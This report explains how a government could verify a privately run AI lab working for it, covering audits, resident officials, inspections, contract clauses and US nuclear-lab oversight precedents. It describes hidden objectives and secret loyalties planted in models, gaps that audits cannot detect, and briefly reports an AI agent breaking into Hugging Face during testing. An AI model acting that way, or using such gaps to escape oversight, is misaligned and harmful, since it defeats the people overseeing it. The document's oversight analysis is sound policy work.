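# How a government could verify what a contractor AI lab does: resident officials, audits and inspections

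## What the government needs to know about its contractor

Private companies develop the most capable AI systems, so a government that wants one for a national project will probably have to hire one of these companies. A contractor lab is an AI company that works for a government under contract but remains privately owned and managed. The government pays for the project and is responsible for the consequences, but the lab's staff write the code, operate the machines and draft the progress reports. Verification means finding out whether those reports are true.

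Governments today mostly buy access to models and do not direct a lab's work. In July 2025 the US Defense Department engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop AI workflows for national security missions, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). British start-ups that win contracts under a £180 million government scheme keep the intellectual property they create, according to *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* (LBC). Buyers and sellers also negotiate over how the product behaves. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines an instruction, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI's Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the direction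 of autonomous weapons, according to *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). A customer can negotiate such terms without seeing a training log, but a government that relies on a lab for a national project needs to see much more of the lab's work.

### Hidden action and hidden information

The principal-agent problem, as economists call it, is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to do what you want when they know more than you do. Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984) distinguishes two versions of the problem, and a government faces both with a contractor lab.

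In a hidden-action problem, the agent does something that the principal cannot observe. Arrow's example is a doctor whose patient cannot check how diligent the doctor was. The patient's recovery is weak evidence of diligence, because recovery also depends on chance. A government has the same problem judging a lab's security. If a year passes without a known theft, the lab may have guarded its systems well, or it may have guarded them poorly and either nobody tried to steal anything or someone succeeded without leaving a sign.

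In a hidden-information problem, the principal may see what the agent does but be unable to judge it, because the agent knows something the principal does not. Arrow gives the example of factory managers in a planned economy, who know what they could produce but have reason to understate it, since a planner who learns the truth will set harder targets. A lab has a similar motive to understate its findings when it discovers that a new model is far better at breaking into computers than anyone expected, because a full report might bring a delay, more tests or a rule about who may use the model. If the lab withholds the finding, the government sees it start using the model but cannot tell that it knew of a reason to wait.

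Arrow's basic model shows the limits of paying a contractor for good results. The agent chooses an action *a*, and the outcome *x* depends partly on *a* and partly on chance. The principal announces beforehand a fee *s(x)* that depends only on the outcome. The agent then picks the action that maximises the expected value of *V[s(x)] − W(a)*, where *V* is the value the agent places on the fee and *W(a)* is the burden of the action. If the agent did not mind risk, the principal could keep a fixed sum and leave the agent everything else, including losses, which would give the agent every reason to take care. Arrow notes that this fails when the risks are large compared with the agent's wealth, as they are here. No company can make good the damage if a hostile state copies a model with military uses, and a company that can lose only what it owns has too little reason to guard against larger losses.

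The remaining option is monitoring, which Arrow treats as an extra observation, *y*, in addition to the outcome, *x*. If *y* carries any information about the agent's action that *x* does not, a fee that depends on both can do better than one that depends on *x* alone. Access logs and unannounced visits are examples of *y*. The result is encouraging, but it leaves out the cost of the observation and assumes that the agent cannot forge it.

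Repeated dealings also help. Arrow describes a test, devised by the economist Roy Radner, in which the principal keeps a running total of outcomes and imposes a severe penalty if the total drops too far below what the agreed effort should yield. An honest agent seldom triggers the penalty, while a persistent shirker eventually does. But the test detects habitual shirking, and a lab that hides one training run produces no long series of poor results to add up.

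*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises Jensen and Meckling's 1976 analysis, which divides the cost of delegation into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding (giving assurances of its own good conduct), and a residual loss from decisions that still diverge from the principal's wishes. For a contractor lab, the residual loss is whatever goes wrong despite the officials and auditors. More monitoring should reduce it, but no realistic budget will eliminate it.

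### A state and its lab are two actors

Some writing on AI competition leaves this problem out. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all tasks of economic or military value. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Abraham, Kavner and Moon set aside the tactics of firms and "assume that countries guide these choices". This is a reasonable way to keep the model small, and they list private firms among the actors that a fuller model would include. But much depends on the assumption, as their payoffs show.

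The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*. If neither accelerates, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of *(A + B)/2*. If one accelerates alone, it wins with probability *1 − x*, where *x* is less than one half, and its expected payoff is *(1 − x)A + xB − c*. With the invented values *A* = 10, *B* = 4, *c* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, mutual restraint is worth 7 to each country and accelerating alone is worth 8.2 − 2 = 6.2, so a government that trusts its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too.

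If a lab values winning exactly as its government does but would bear only a quarter of the cost, acceleration is worth 8.2 − 0.5, or 7.7, to the lab, which is more than the 7 it would get from restraint. The lab therefore gains by speeding up in secret, which makes its government unknowingly break a sincere promise of restraint.

Governments and labs do fall out. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused the US defence secretary's request to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* recounts from reports by Reuters and Al Jazeera. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which ended its military contracts. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Anthropic refused openly,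 but a lab could act on a disagreement secretly if the government cannot see the work involved.

The gap also matters for treaties. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart wrote mainly about how states could check one another, but noted that many of the same methods would work on companies at home. A government has to check its own labs first, because it cannot honestly vouch to a rival for a lab it has not examined.

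### Training runs, weights and internal deployments

A training run is one continuous use of computing power to create or modify an AI model. Software repeatedly passes data through the model on many specialised chips at once and adjusts the model to bring its output closer to a target. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists the records a lab can tie to a particular run: the datasets and their versions, the training code and settings, the software environment, the type of chip, the start and end times, and digests of the logs and the finished model. A digest is a short string that software computes from a file, and any change to the file changes the string. If the lab signs the records and binds them to the model's digest, an outsider can confirm that they belong to that exact model. The signature does not establish that the lab filled in the records honestly or recorded every run.

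Physical traces of computing are harder for a lab to leave out. Working chips draw power, exchange data with nearby chips and can't do other work at the same time. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose detecting this activity with power meters and network taps, but say that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, and the original stays in place, so nothing is missing to reveal the theft. Inspectors can look for traces of copying in the list of stored copies, the log of who opened them, and the flow of data out of the building. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that preventing theft by a determined state may be impossible without government help. The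 government may therefore have to supply some of the protection that it is checking.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the lab, for example to write code or run experiments, including before or without public release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that developers might deploy certain dangerous systems only internally, in which case tests of the public product would not cover them. Internal deployment leaves traces in the list of accounts with permission to use the model, the logs of what it did, and the chip time used for inference (running a finished model rather than training one). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that hardware could issue receipts for inference work, to back up a lab's account of its deployments.

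### The six claims

A contractor lab makes six claims to its government, some of them outright and some by saying nothing.

| Claim | How it could be false | Where to look for traces |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are secure | An outsider or an employee has copied them | Access logs, stored copies, outgoing data |
| The lab declares every large training run | A run is missing from the list or appears under another label | Job records, chip time, power use |
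| Models carry no hidden objectives | A model pursues an aim that its tests did not bring out | Training data and code, saved versions, test results |
| Internal deployments match the reports | Staff use a model earlier, more widely or with more freedom than the reports admit | Permissions, usage logs, interviews |
| The lab reports its incidents | Managers sit on a break-in or a model's misbehaviour, or decide that it does not count | Security alerts, internal messages, interviews |
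| Government-funded computing power goes to government work | The lab uses it for commercial products | Job records, bills, chip time |

Baker and colleagues divide checking the claim about training runs into two tasks. One is to check that the runs on the list happened as described. The other is to check that the list is complete, including any runs on chips the lab rents or keeps elsewhere. The second task is harder because there is no document to start from.

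A lab may also be unaware of a hidden objective in its own model, so it can report in good faith that there is none and be wrong. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluating models as still in its early stages, and expect that many important properties may remain impossible to evaluate even if the verifier can be sure of testing the right model. Somebody might also plant an objective on purpose. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses secret loyalties, in which a model covertly serves a particular person or group, and argues that they would probably be easier to install undetected in a single centralised project, since fewer independent experts could expose them. It also raises concerns about a project that is too close to the government. Officials are an imperfect safeguard against secret loyalties because their own superiors may want the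 model to have one.

### An invented contractor

The worked examples use an invented company, Fennmoor. It employs 4,000 people, has 200,000 accelerator chips (the specialised processors used to train and run AI models) and runs 1,000 large computing jobs a month.

Fennmoor's 200,000 chips can supply 144 million chip-hours over a 30-day month of 720 hours. Suppose that its records account for 97 per cent of them. The remaining 4.32 million chip-hours are equivalent to 6,000 chips running day and night. Faulty or idle machines might explain the whole gap, but it is also big enough to hide a cluster that matters. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a modest cluster which, joined to others like it, could carry out a large training run.

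Officials are scarce too. Spending one hour on each job would take them 1,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for six people. A half-hour conversation with every employee would take twice as long.

### What officials, auditors and inspectors can each see

A resident official is a government employee who regularly works inside the lab. An embedded evaluator also works there but belongs to an outside, non-government body. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for supervisors like those in bank regulation, who read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at all levels. They could learn of a jump in a model's abilities before the lab publishes it, follow how the lab uses its own AI tools, and hear arguments that are left out of reports. But they depend heavily on what lab employees choose to show them, and Wills concedes that supervisors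 can grow deferential, especially when the industry pays far better than the government.

An audit checks an organisation's claims and practices against a stated standard and ends in a written conclusion. Auditors see less of the lab's daily work than resident officials do but more of its records, and they can examine one security control or one sample of jobs in detail. The reliability of their conclusion depends on how much they had to take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible. They also warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A clean audit of Fennmoor in March would mean that its records met the standard that month, provided they had not been falsified.

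Inspectors examine premises, systems or records directly, with or without notice. They can count chips, check whether a door is locked, or ask an engineer to open a log while they watch. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately, whereas most of the technical methods they survey need years of research. However, inspectors can't tell what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it. Power readings help only a little if a lab wants to mislead them, though Scher and Thiergart expect the readings to be more useful if inspectors also get temporary access to the code.

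Suppose Fennmoor's managers leave a run off the declared list. An auditor who samples from the list will not find it. An inspector who happens to pick the right hall may find busy chips for which nobody can produce a job record. The resident official, who heard two engineers complain about the run over lunch, can tell the inspector which hall to pick.

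## Writing rights of access into contracts and law

Even if inspectors know which hall to visit, they need the right to enter it. A government can write that right into a contract as a customer or into a statute as a regulator, or it can rely on whatever access the lab offers. Ordinary US procurement contracts give the government much less access than it would need to test the six claims, so it would have to draft most of the terms itself.

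### What ordinary contracts allow

The usual starting point is clause 52.215-2 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing. In its June 2020 wording, the clause defines "records" to include data of any type and in any form, which covers a training log, but the powers to examine those records are narrower. If the contract reimburses the company's costs, the contracting officer may examine records that bear on those costs and visit the plants doing the work. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, may examine records directly pertinent to the contract and interview current employees about its transactions. The company must normally keep the records available for three years after final payment, but the Comptroller General cannot make it create records it would not otherwise keep.

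These powers suit an auditor who suspects overcharging. Suppose a cost-reimbursement contract pays for 50,000 of Fennmoor's 200,000 chips. The auditor can check the bills and job records for those 50,000. A secret run on the other 150,000 costs the government nothing, so it would not appear in the costs Fennmoor claims. The auditor also cannot work out how many chip-hours are missing across the company, because that requires records for every chip.

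The Energy Department has a stronger clause, 970.5204-3, for its management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run government-owned laboratories. Records that the contractor acquires or generates in performing the contract belong to the government, apart from listed categories such as personnel files and confidential financial information. In the clause's 2014 wording, officials may inspect, copy and audit even those exceptions at all reasonable times. An AI company that already owned its models would fight the ownership terms, but the inspection terms would be easier to borrow. They would still need to be widened, because they cover only records made under the contract. That limit matters far more at a company with millions of other customers than at a site that exists to do the government's work.

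Most purchases of AI carry weaker rights than either clause. When an agency buys a commercial product or service under the FAR, the contracting officer has no general right to audit the seller's costs, on the assumption that competition has set a fair price. The Comptroller General can still see directly pertinent records on larger negotiated purchases. The FAR does not apply to "other transaction" agreements, which Congress created to attract companies that dislike procurement rules. The two sides negotiate nearly every term of these agreements. For Defense Department prototype agreements worth more than $5 million, the law requires a clause giving the Comptroller General access to records, with exceptions for some companies that have not recently accepted government audits.

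The Defense Department used this form for frontier AI in 2025. Its notice of OpenAI's award in June described a fixed-amount prototype agreement worth $200 million, and Anthropic described its own award in July as a two-year prototype agreement with the same ceiling. An agreement of this type could contain stronger access rights than any FAR contract, because nothing stops the parties from agreeing to them. But the government has to ask, and it has to ask before it depends on the lab. (The government also began a general rewrite of the FAR in 2025, so anyone borrowing from the standard clauses should check the version then in force.)

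### Powers under statute

A statute can reach labs that would never sign such a contract. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department and sort developers by size. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

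Large developers would have to register each year, naming their main owners, before they could develop or operate a frontier model. They would also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed it. Neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the audit's result. The auditor would have timely access to all the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the audit.

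This audit checks a company against promises it wrote itself, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for them. Very large developers would face a stricter test, because each would have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. The verifier would see unredacted material on request and examine internal use of models as well as public release. At least every six months, it would report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so that the developer could not soften the report first. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals.

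The penalties reach $1 million a day for most violations and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, but only $10,000 a day for failing to register. Because of a gap in the drafting, the daily fines for breaching verification duties do not cover the duties to keep assessment records for five years and to show the government the unredacted report. A lab would therefore face a daily fine for turning the verifier away but not for shredding its supporting papers. The Attorney General could seek an injunction to enforce either of the omitted duties, but it would be little use once the papers were gone.

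The bill would only partly help a government customer. Officials would mostly learn about a lab from reports by a verifier that the lab had hired, though the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. The verifier would look for catastrophic risk and have no duty to check whether government chips were used for government work. The bill could also miss training runs below its computing threshold. If the capacity missing from Fennmoor's records, equal to 6,000 chips, ran for 30 days at 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, it would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, one-sixteenth of the threshold. The bill would not cover a new, specialised model trained in that run, but it would cover a modified version of a model already above the threshold, because the count includes the original training.

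None of this is law. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, has been reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

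The other change would let stricter state laws stand. A clause in the original stops states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Trahan outlined the change on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

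A definition can easily defeat an access power, as a competing proposal shows. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would have companies report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a shutdown. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, while the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might well not have covered the breach that prompted it. A contract that gives access to "deployed systems" would exclude unreleased models in the same way.

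The European Union's AI Act already gives the European Commission rights of access. Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model. It can also evaluate the model if those documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and may ask for access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026.

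For a national project, the Act's exclusions matter more than its fines. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, or to research and development on a model before it reaches the market or enters service. A European government that hired a lab to build a secret defence system could not count on the Commission to check it, and would have to write the powers to do so into its contract.

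### Access that labs grant voluntarily

Labs have let governments test their models without being legally required to. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Agreements like these are quick to set up, and they let government scientists build skill in testing. But they mainly concern the model, and an evaluator given a finished model cannot tell whether the lab has trained another one.

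President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 keeps the voluntary approach. It directs agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would make such reviews compulsory and assign them to the National Security Agency. In his view, outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

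The White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes beyond model testing. Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company that shut out its auditor would only be breaking a promise.

Voluntary access is most useful as a trial. A lab that has already let evaluators read its internal logs without harm will find it hard to argue that a contract requiring the same access is unworkable. But voluntary access fails as a safeguard when it matters most, because a lab with something to hide can end it or quietly narrow it.

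### How much confidence the access can buy

"Access" can mean anything from an account on a test server to free movement around the building, so a government should decide how much it needs before it negotiates. The four assurance levels in Brundage and colleagues are useful because they link each degree of access to the deceptions it would leave undetected. The paper's cost figures are loose estimates.

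| Level | Access | Duration and cost | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system through its programming interface, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents; written statements by the company | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Undeclared runs; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
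| 2, moderate | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use; past incidents; staff interviews | Months; about $1 million or more | Negligence; favourable test results picked out from the rest; basic security failures | Undeclared runs; problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Full access to all models; training data; detailed compute accounting; any relevant employee; any system or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undeclared runs, if the compute accounting is good enough | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties; doctored chips |
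| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs throughout; several independent audit teams; inspections at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

For a government customer, the most important difference is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 auditor can reproduce the lab's tests and interview its staff for months and still miss an undeclared training run, because the auditor assumes the samples are representative and nobody is lying. A Level 2 audit would support a conclusion that Fennmoor followed its release procedure for a particular model, but not that its list of large runs is complete.

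Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to be workable by mid-2026. They gave early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4 as possible dates if large investments began soon, but marked both as uncertain. So a government that signs a contract now can't demand level 4 from the start, but it can include the rights that level 4 needs and use them as the tools become available. Some of these rights, such as short-notice inspections, need no new tools.

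Cost is a poor reason to stop at the first level. A very large developer under the U.S. House of Representatives bill spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. A $1 million audit would be 0.03 per cent of that annual spending, and a $5 million audit 0.15 per cent. The shortage of people who can do the work is a much bigger constraint than money.

### Clauses for a contract

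A government could propose the following terms to Fennmoor. This draft is in plain language with invented time limits, and lawyers would make it longer.

| Subject | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Records | The lab shall record every computing job on every chip that it owns or rents, whoever the work is for, and show the records on request. Officials may also read security logs, incident files, test results and the papers behind decisions about models. |
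| People | Officials may interview any employee or contractor in private. The lab shall not punish anyone for answering. |
| Premises | Officials may enter any site that holds the lab's model weights or runs its computing jobs, at any hour, with or without notice. |
| Live systems | Officials may choose a query and watch an engineer run it on the working system. They may test any model in use inside the lab, with its safeguards on or off. |
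| Retention | The lab shall keep the records of a model until five years after it deletes the last copy, and shall delete nothing that an official has asked about. |
| Deadlines | The lab shall show existing logs within one working day and answer other requests within ten. The government shall finish any review that holds up the lab's work within 30 days. |
| Refusal | If the lab refuses a request or misses a deadline without adequate reason, the government may presume that the evidence would have contradicted the lab's claim, until the lab produces it. |
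| Remedies | The government may give written notice on the first day of a breach, withhold part of the next payment after five days, suspend the lab's use of government-funded chips after fifteen, and end the contract after thirty. The duties to keep and show records survive the end of the contract. |

The records clause will cause the most trouble, because it covers work that the government is not paying for. Officials need this coverage because they cannot confirm that every large run in the company is on the list by checking only a quarter of its chips. Fennmoor's lawyers would still call the clause overreach, as it would be in an ordinary purchase. A compromise would give officials only the size, time and location of each private job, with a right to ask for more about the largest. The clause also requires the lab to create records, which the Comptroller General cannot demand under the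 standard FAR clause. Where Fennmoor rents chips, it would have to put matching terms in its contract with the cloud company, because the officials' rights would not otherwise extend to that company.

Officials should choose the log query themselves and watch it run, because a lab can edit an exported file before handing it over. Watching does not prove that the log is accurate, but it gives the lab less time to alter it.

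Deadlines have to bind the government as well. A slow review costs the lab money, and a lab that expects endless reviews has a reason to hide things. Gottheimer's bill, as MeriTalk describes it, allows 30 days for review, with a possible extension of 30 more, and generally lets the developer deploy if the government doesn't finish in time. That gives officials a reason to finish on time, but it also rewards a lab for stalling. The contract should therefore pause the review period whenever an answer from the lab is overdue.

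Under the refusal clause, a lab that withholds evidence is treated as if the evidence were unfavourable, which lawyers call an adverse inference. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw such inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cite two financial auditing standards as precedent. That precedent is weaker than the recommendation, because a financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. Either response marks the accounts as unverified, not as false. A lab with a secret run would benefit if refusing access only left its claims unverified.

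Suppose officials ask for the job logs from the halls concerned to account for the 4.32 million chip-hours missing from Fennmoor's records, and Fennmoor refuses, citing a confidential commercial project. Without the clause, officials can report only that they could not tell what the chips were doing. The clause means the government may treat the hours as an undeclared training run unless Fennmoor produces the logs. This could be unjust to a lab whose logging software had really crashed, so a neutral arbitrator should decide within days whether the lab's reason is adequate. Brundage and colleagues also want a fair process for such disputes.

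A contract needs graded penalties because a government that depends on one lab will hardly ever end the contract, and the lab knows it. A small deduction from the lab's payment, applied almost automatically when it misses a deadline, is a more credible threat. Audits need penalties or other measures to back them up because outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). How large the deductions must be to deter cheating depends on how likely the government is to catch it.

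These remedies may conflict with the U.S. House of Representatives bill. Under the bill, federal agencies could restrict a lab's development or internal use of a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders, and any other action taken on that ground would be unenforceable. Read literally, the provision might apply to an agency that suspended work under its own contract because a model looked dangerous. Careful drafters would tie each remedy to a breach of the contract, such as a refused inspection or a missing log, and would ask Congress to exempt contract remedies expressly.

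### Trade secrets and security

The lab's best objection is that access creates risk. Any official who can read the training code could leak it, and a foreign intelligence service could steal any new account on the system that holds the weights. An auditor who works for several labs may carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. The objection deserves a serious answer because inspections are partly meant to check that the weights are secure, and one that led to their theft would be a disaster.

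Letting auditors inspect confidential material without taking it away addresses much of the concern about confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues describe auditors working at the company's premises or on monitored devices, with different auditors assigned to different parts of the business. They borrow from corporate mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files in an isolated "clean room" and stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a lab could forbid its annual auditor to take notes or remove papers. Its restrictions on licensed verifiers would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the verifiers would have to disclose any that materially limited their work. The rule for licensed verifiers is the better model for a contract, because a ban on note-taking can make a long log almost impossible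 to analyse.

Software could limit what the auditor sees by running a test on a protected chip, so that the auditor never receives the model's weights and the lab never learns the questions. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with OpenMined's tool PySyft, but only on small systems outside normal operation, so for now a government would have to rely on locked rooms and vetted people.

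The added risk also depends on how many people already have access. If 300 Fennmoor engineers can read the weights, giving six officials the same permission increases that number by 2 per cent. But a foreign intelligence service might find an official a more tempting target than an average engineer, so the officials should not have standing permission. When they need to see the weights, they can ask an engineer to open the file while they watch. Most of their questions concern logs and job records, which contain no weights.

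A lab may also fear that government officials who see its research plans could pass them to a favoured competitor, or use them as leverage when the lab refuses a request. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows that such refusals happen. Secure rooms don't prevent this misuse, because the officials are authorised to have the information. The contract should limit officials to using what they learn for verification, require a log of what they look at, and give the lab a remedy if they break the rule. If the lab can hold officials to those limits, it also has less excuse for turning them away.

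## How the United States oversees contractors that run its national laboratories

At its own national laboratories, the US Energy Department already has most of the rights in that draft contract. It owns the sites, stations officials on them and can read almost any record. Even so, its officials have missed some serious faults, tolerated others, and spent a lot of time on minor matters.

### A public site under private management

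Companies, universities or groups of them run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories under management and operating contracts. The government decides what a laboratory works on and the contractor decides how, according to the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (2015), which Congress created. The operator is often a company formed solely for that job, such as Triad National Security at Los Alamos in New Mexico. When the government changes operators, the new one takes over the buildings, equipment and most of the staff.

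These contracts usually take up 80 to 90 per cent of the budgets of the department and of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), its semi-independent nuclear weapons agency. The figure comes from *NNSA Contractor Commuting* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

A federal field office, also called a site office, works alongside the contractor. Its staff follow the daily work, review documents and walk through the buildings. The office at Lawrence Livermore in California did more than 1,000 walkthroughs a year at the time of the commission's review.

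In 2024, NNSA had about 1,800 federal staff overseeing more than 55,000 contractor employees, or about one for every 31, according to GAO. Los Alamos had about 18,000 contractor employees in May 2025. Its field office has far fewer than the roughly 590 officials that ratio would imply, because the 1,800 include headquarters staff.

Within the field office, the contracting officer has the legal authority to change the contract and approve certain costs. These officers can review spending plans closely. When Triad wanted the government to pay about $74.4 million over six years for staff shuttles, parking and fare subsidies, the contracting officers asked for a second draft, which arrived in May 2025, and then a third, which they were still reviewing in September. Headquarters would make the final decision. Yet NNSA did not plan to audit the bus services independently, because Triad would be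 mainly responsible for checking its own subcontractors.

Each year NNSA also writes a performance evaluation plan that sets goals for the contractor. Officials score the results at year's end and use the score to determine how much of the available fee the contractor earns. The commission put the available fee at $63.4 million for Los Alamos, or 3.17 per cent of its budget from the department, and at $28.1 million, or 1.56 per cent, for Sandia. The government reimburses the contractor's allowable costs separately, so the fee makes up most of what an operator can earn.

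A contractor assurance system is the contractor's own programme for finding and reporting its faults. The contractor assesses its own work, collects complaints from staff, tracks each problem until someone fixes it, and shares the data with the field office. Officials approve the system, check that it works and save their own inspections for the riskiest activities, so they learn much of what they know from the contractor. According to the commission, relying on these systems allowed some site offices to halve their staff.

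Four outside bodies check both the contractor and the field office.

| Body | Reports to | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department inspector general | The Secretary of Energy and Congress | Audits and criminal investigations | Can recommend changes but not order them |
| Office of Enterprise Assessments | The Secretary of Energy | Inspections of safety, physical security and cyber security | Belongs to the department it inspects |
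| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The President and Congress | Nuclear safety reviews; resident inspectors at the main weapons sites, whose reports it publishes | Covers only defence nuclear facilities; cannot order changes |
| GAO | Congress | Audits of costs, staffing and management | Studies particular questions and has no permanent staff on site |

The safety board's resident inspectors are unusual because they work on site but do not belong to the agency that needs the work done. The board is the only independent technical overseer of operations at these facilities, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *FY 2025 OIG Performance Report* (2026). It makes formal recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy must accept or reject. The board averaged fewer than 1.5 recommendations a year between 1995 and 2014, and the Secretary accepted all of them, three with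 conditions, according to the commission's technical volume (Department of Energy, 2015).

In 2018, however, the Energy Department issued an order that reduced the facilities and information the board could see. Congress strengthened the board's legal right of access at the end of 2019, and the department revised its order the next year. An outside inspector at an AI lab would need a similar legal right, because the agency in charge of the project could otherwise restrict access to avoid embarrassment.

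### Rocky Flats: officials who wanted the product

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. Rockwell International ran it for the Energy Department, which had an office on the site. In June 1989 dozens of agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched the plant. They got inside by arranging a meeting with plant managers and department officials about a supposed terrorist threat.

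Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes, five of them felonies, and paid an $18.5 million fine. The offences included illegally storing hazardous waste and polluting local water. The most alarming allegation, that the plant secretly burned waste at night, did not lead to a charge.

The department could hardly claim it didn't know, because an internal memo from 1986 had already described some of the plant's waste facilities as illegal. The FBI quoted the memo in its application for the search warrant. But the department also needed the plutonium parts that Rockwell was supplying. GAO reported in October 1989 that Rockwell's award fees did not adequately reflect its environmental, safety and health problems. Prosecutors later cited the department's culture of putting production ahead of environmental law as one reason for not charging individuals.

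A government could easily repeat this mistake with an AI lab. A defence ministry that needs a model by spring has a reason to overlook a security fault that would take until summer to fix, and its officials at the lab will know what their superiors want. The investigators at Rocky Flats came from agencies that were not responsible for delivering weapons. Some of the people who check an AI lab should likewise come from a body that gains nothing if the model arrives on time.

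### Y-12: officials who thought they could not intervene

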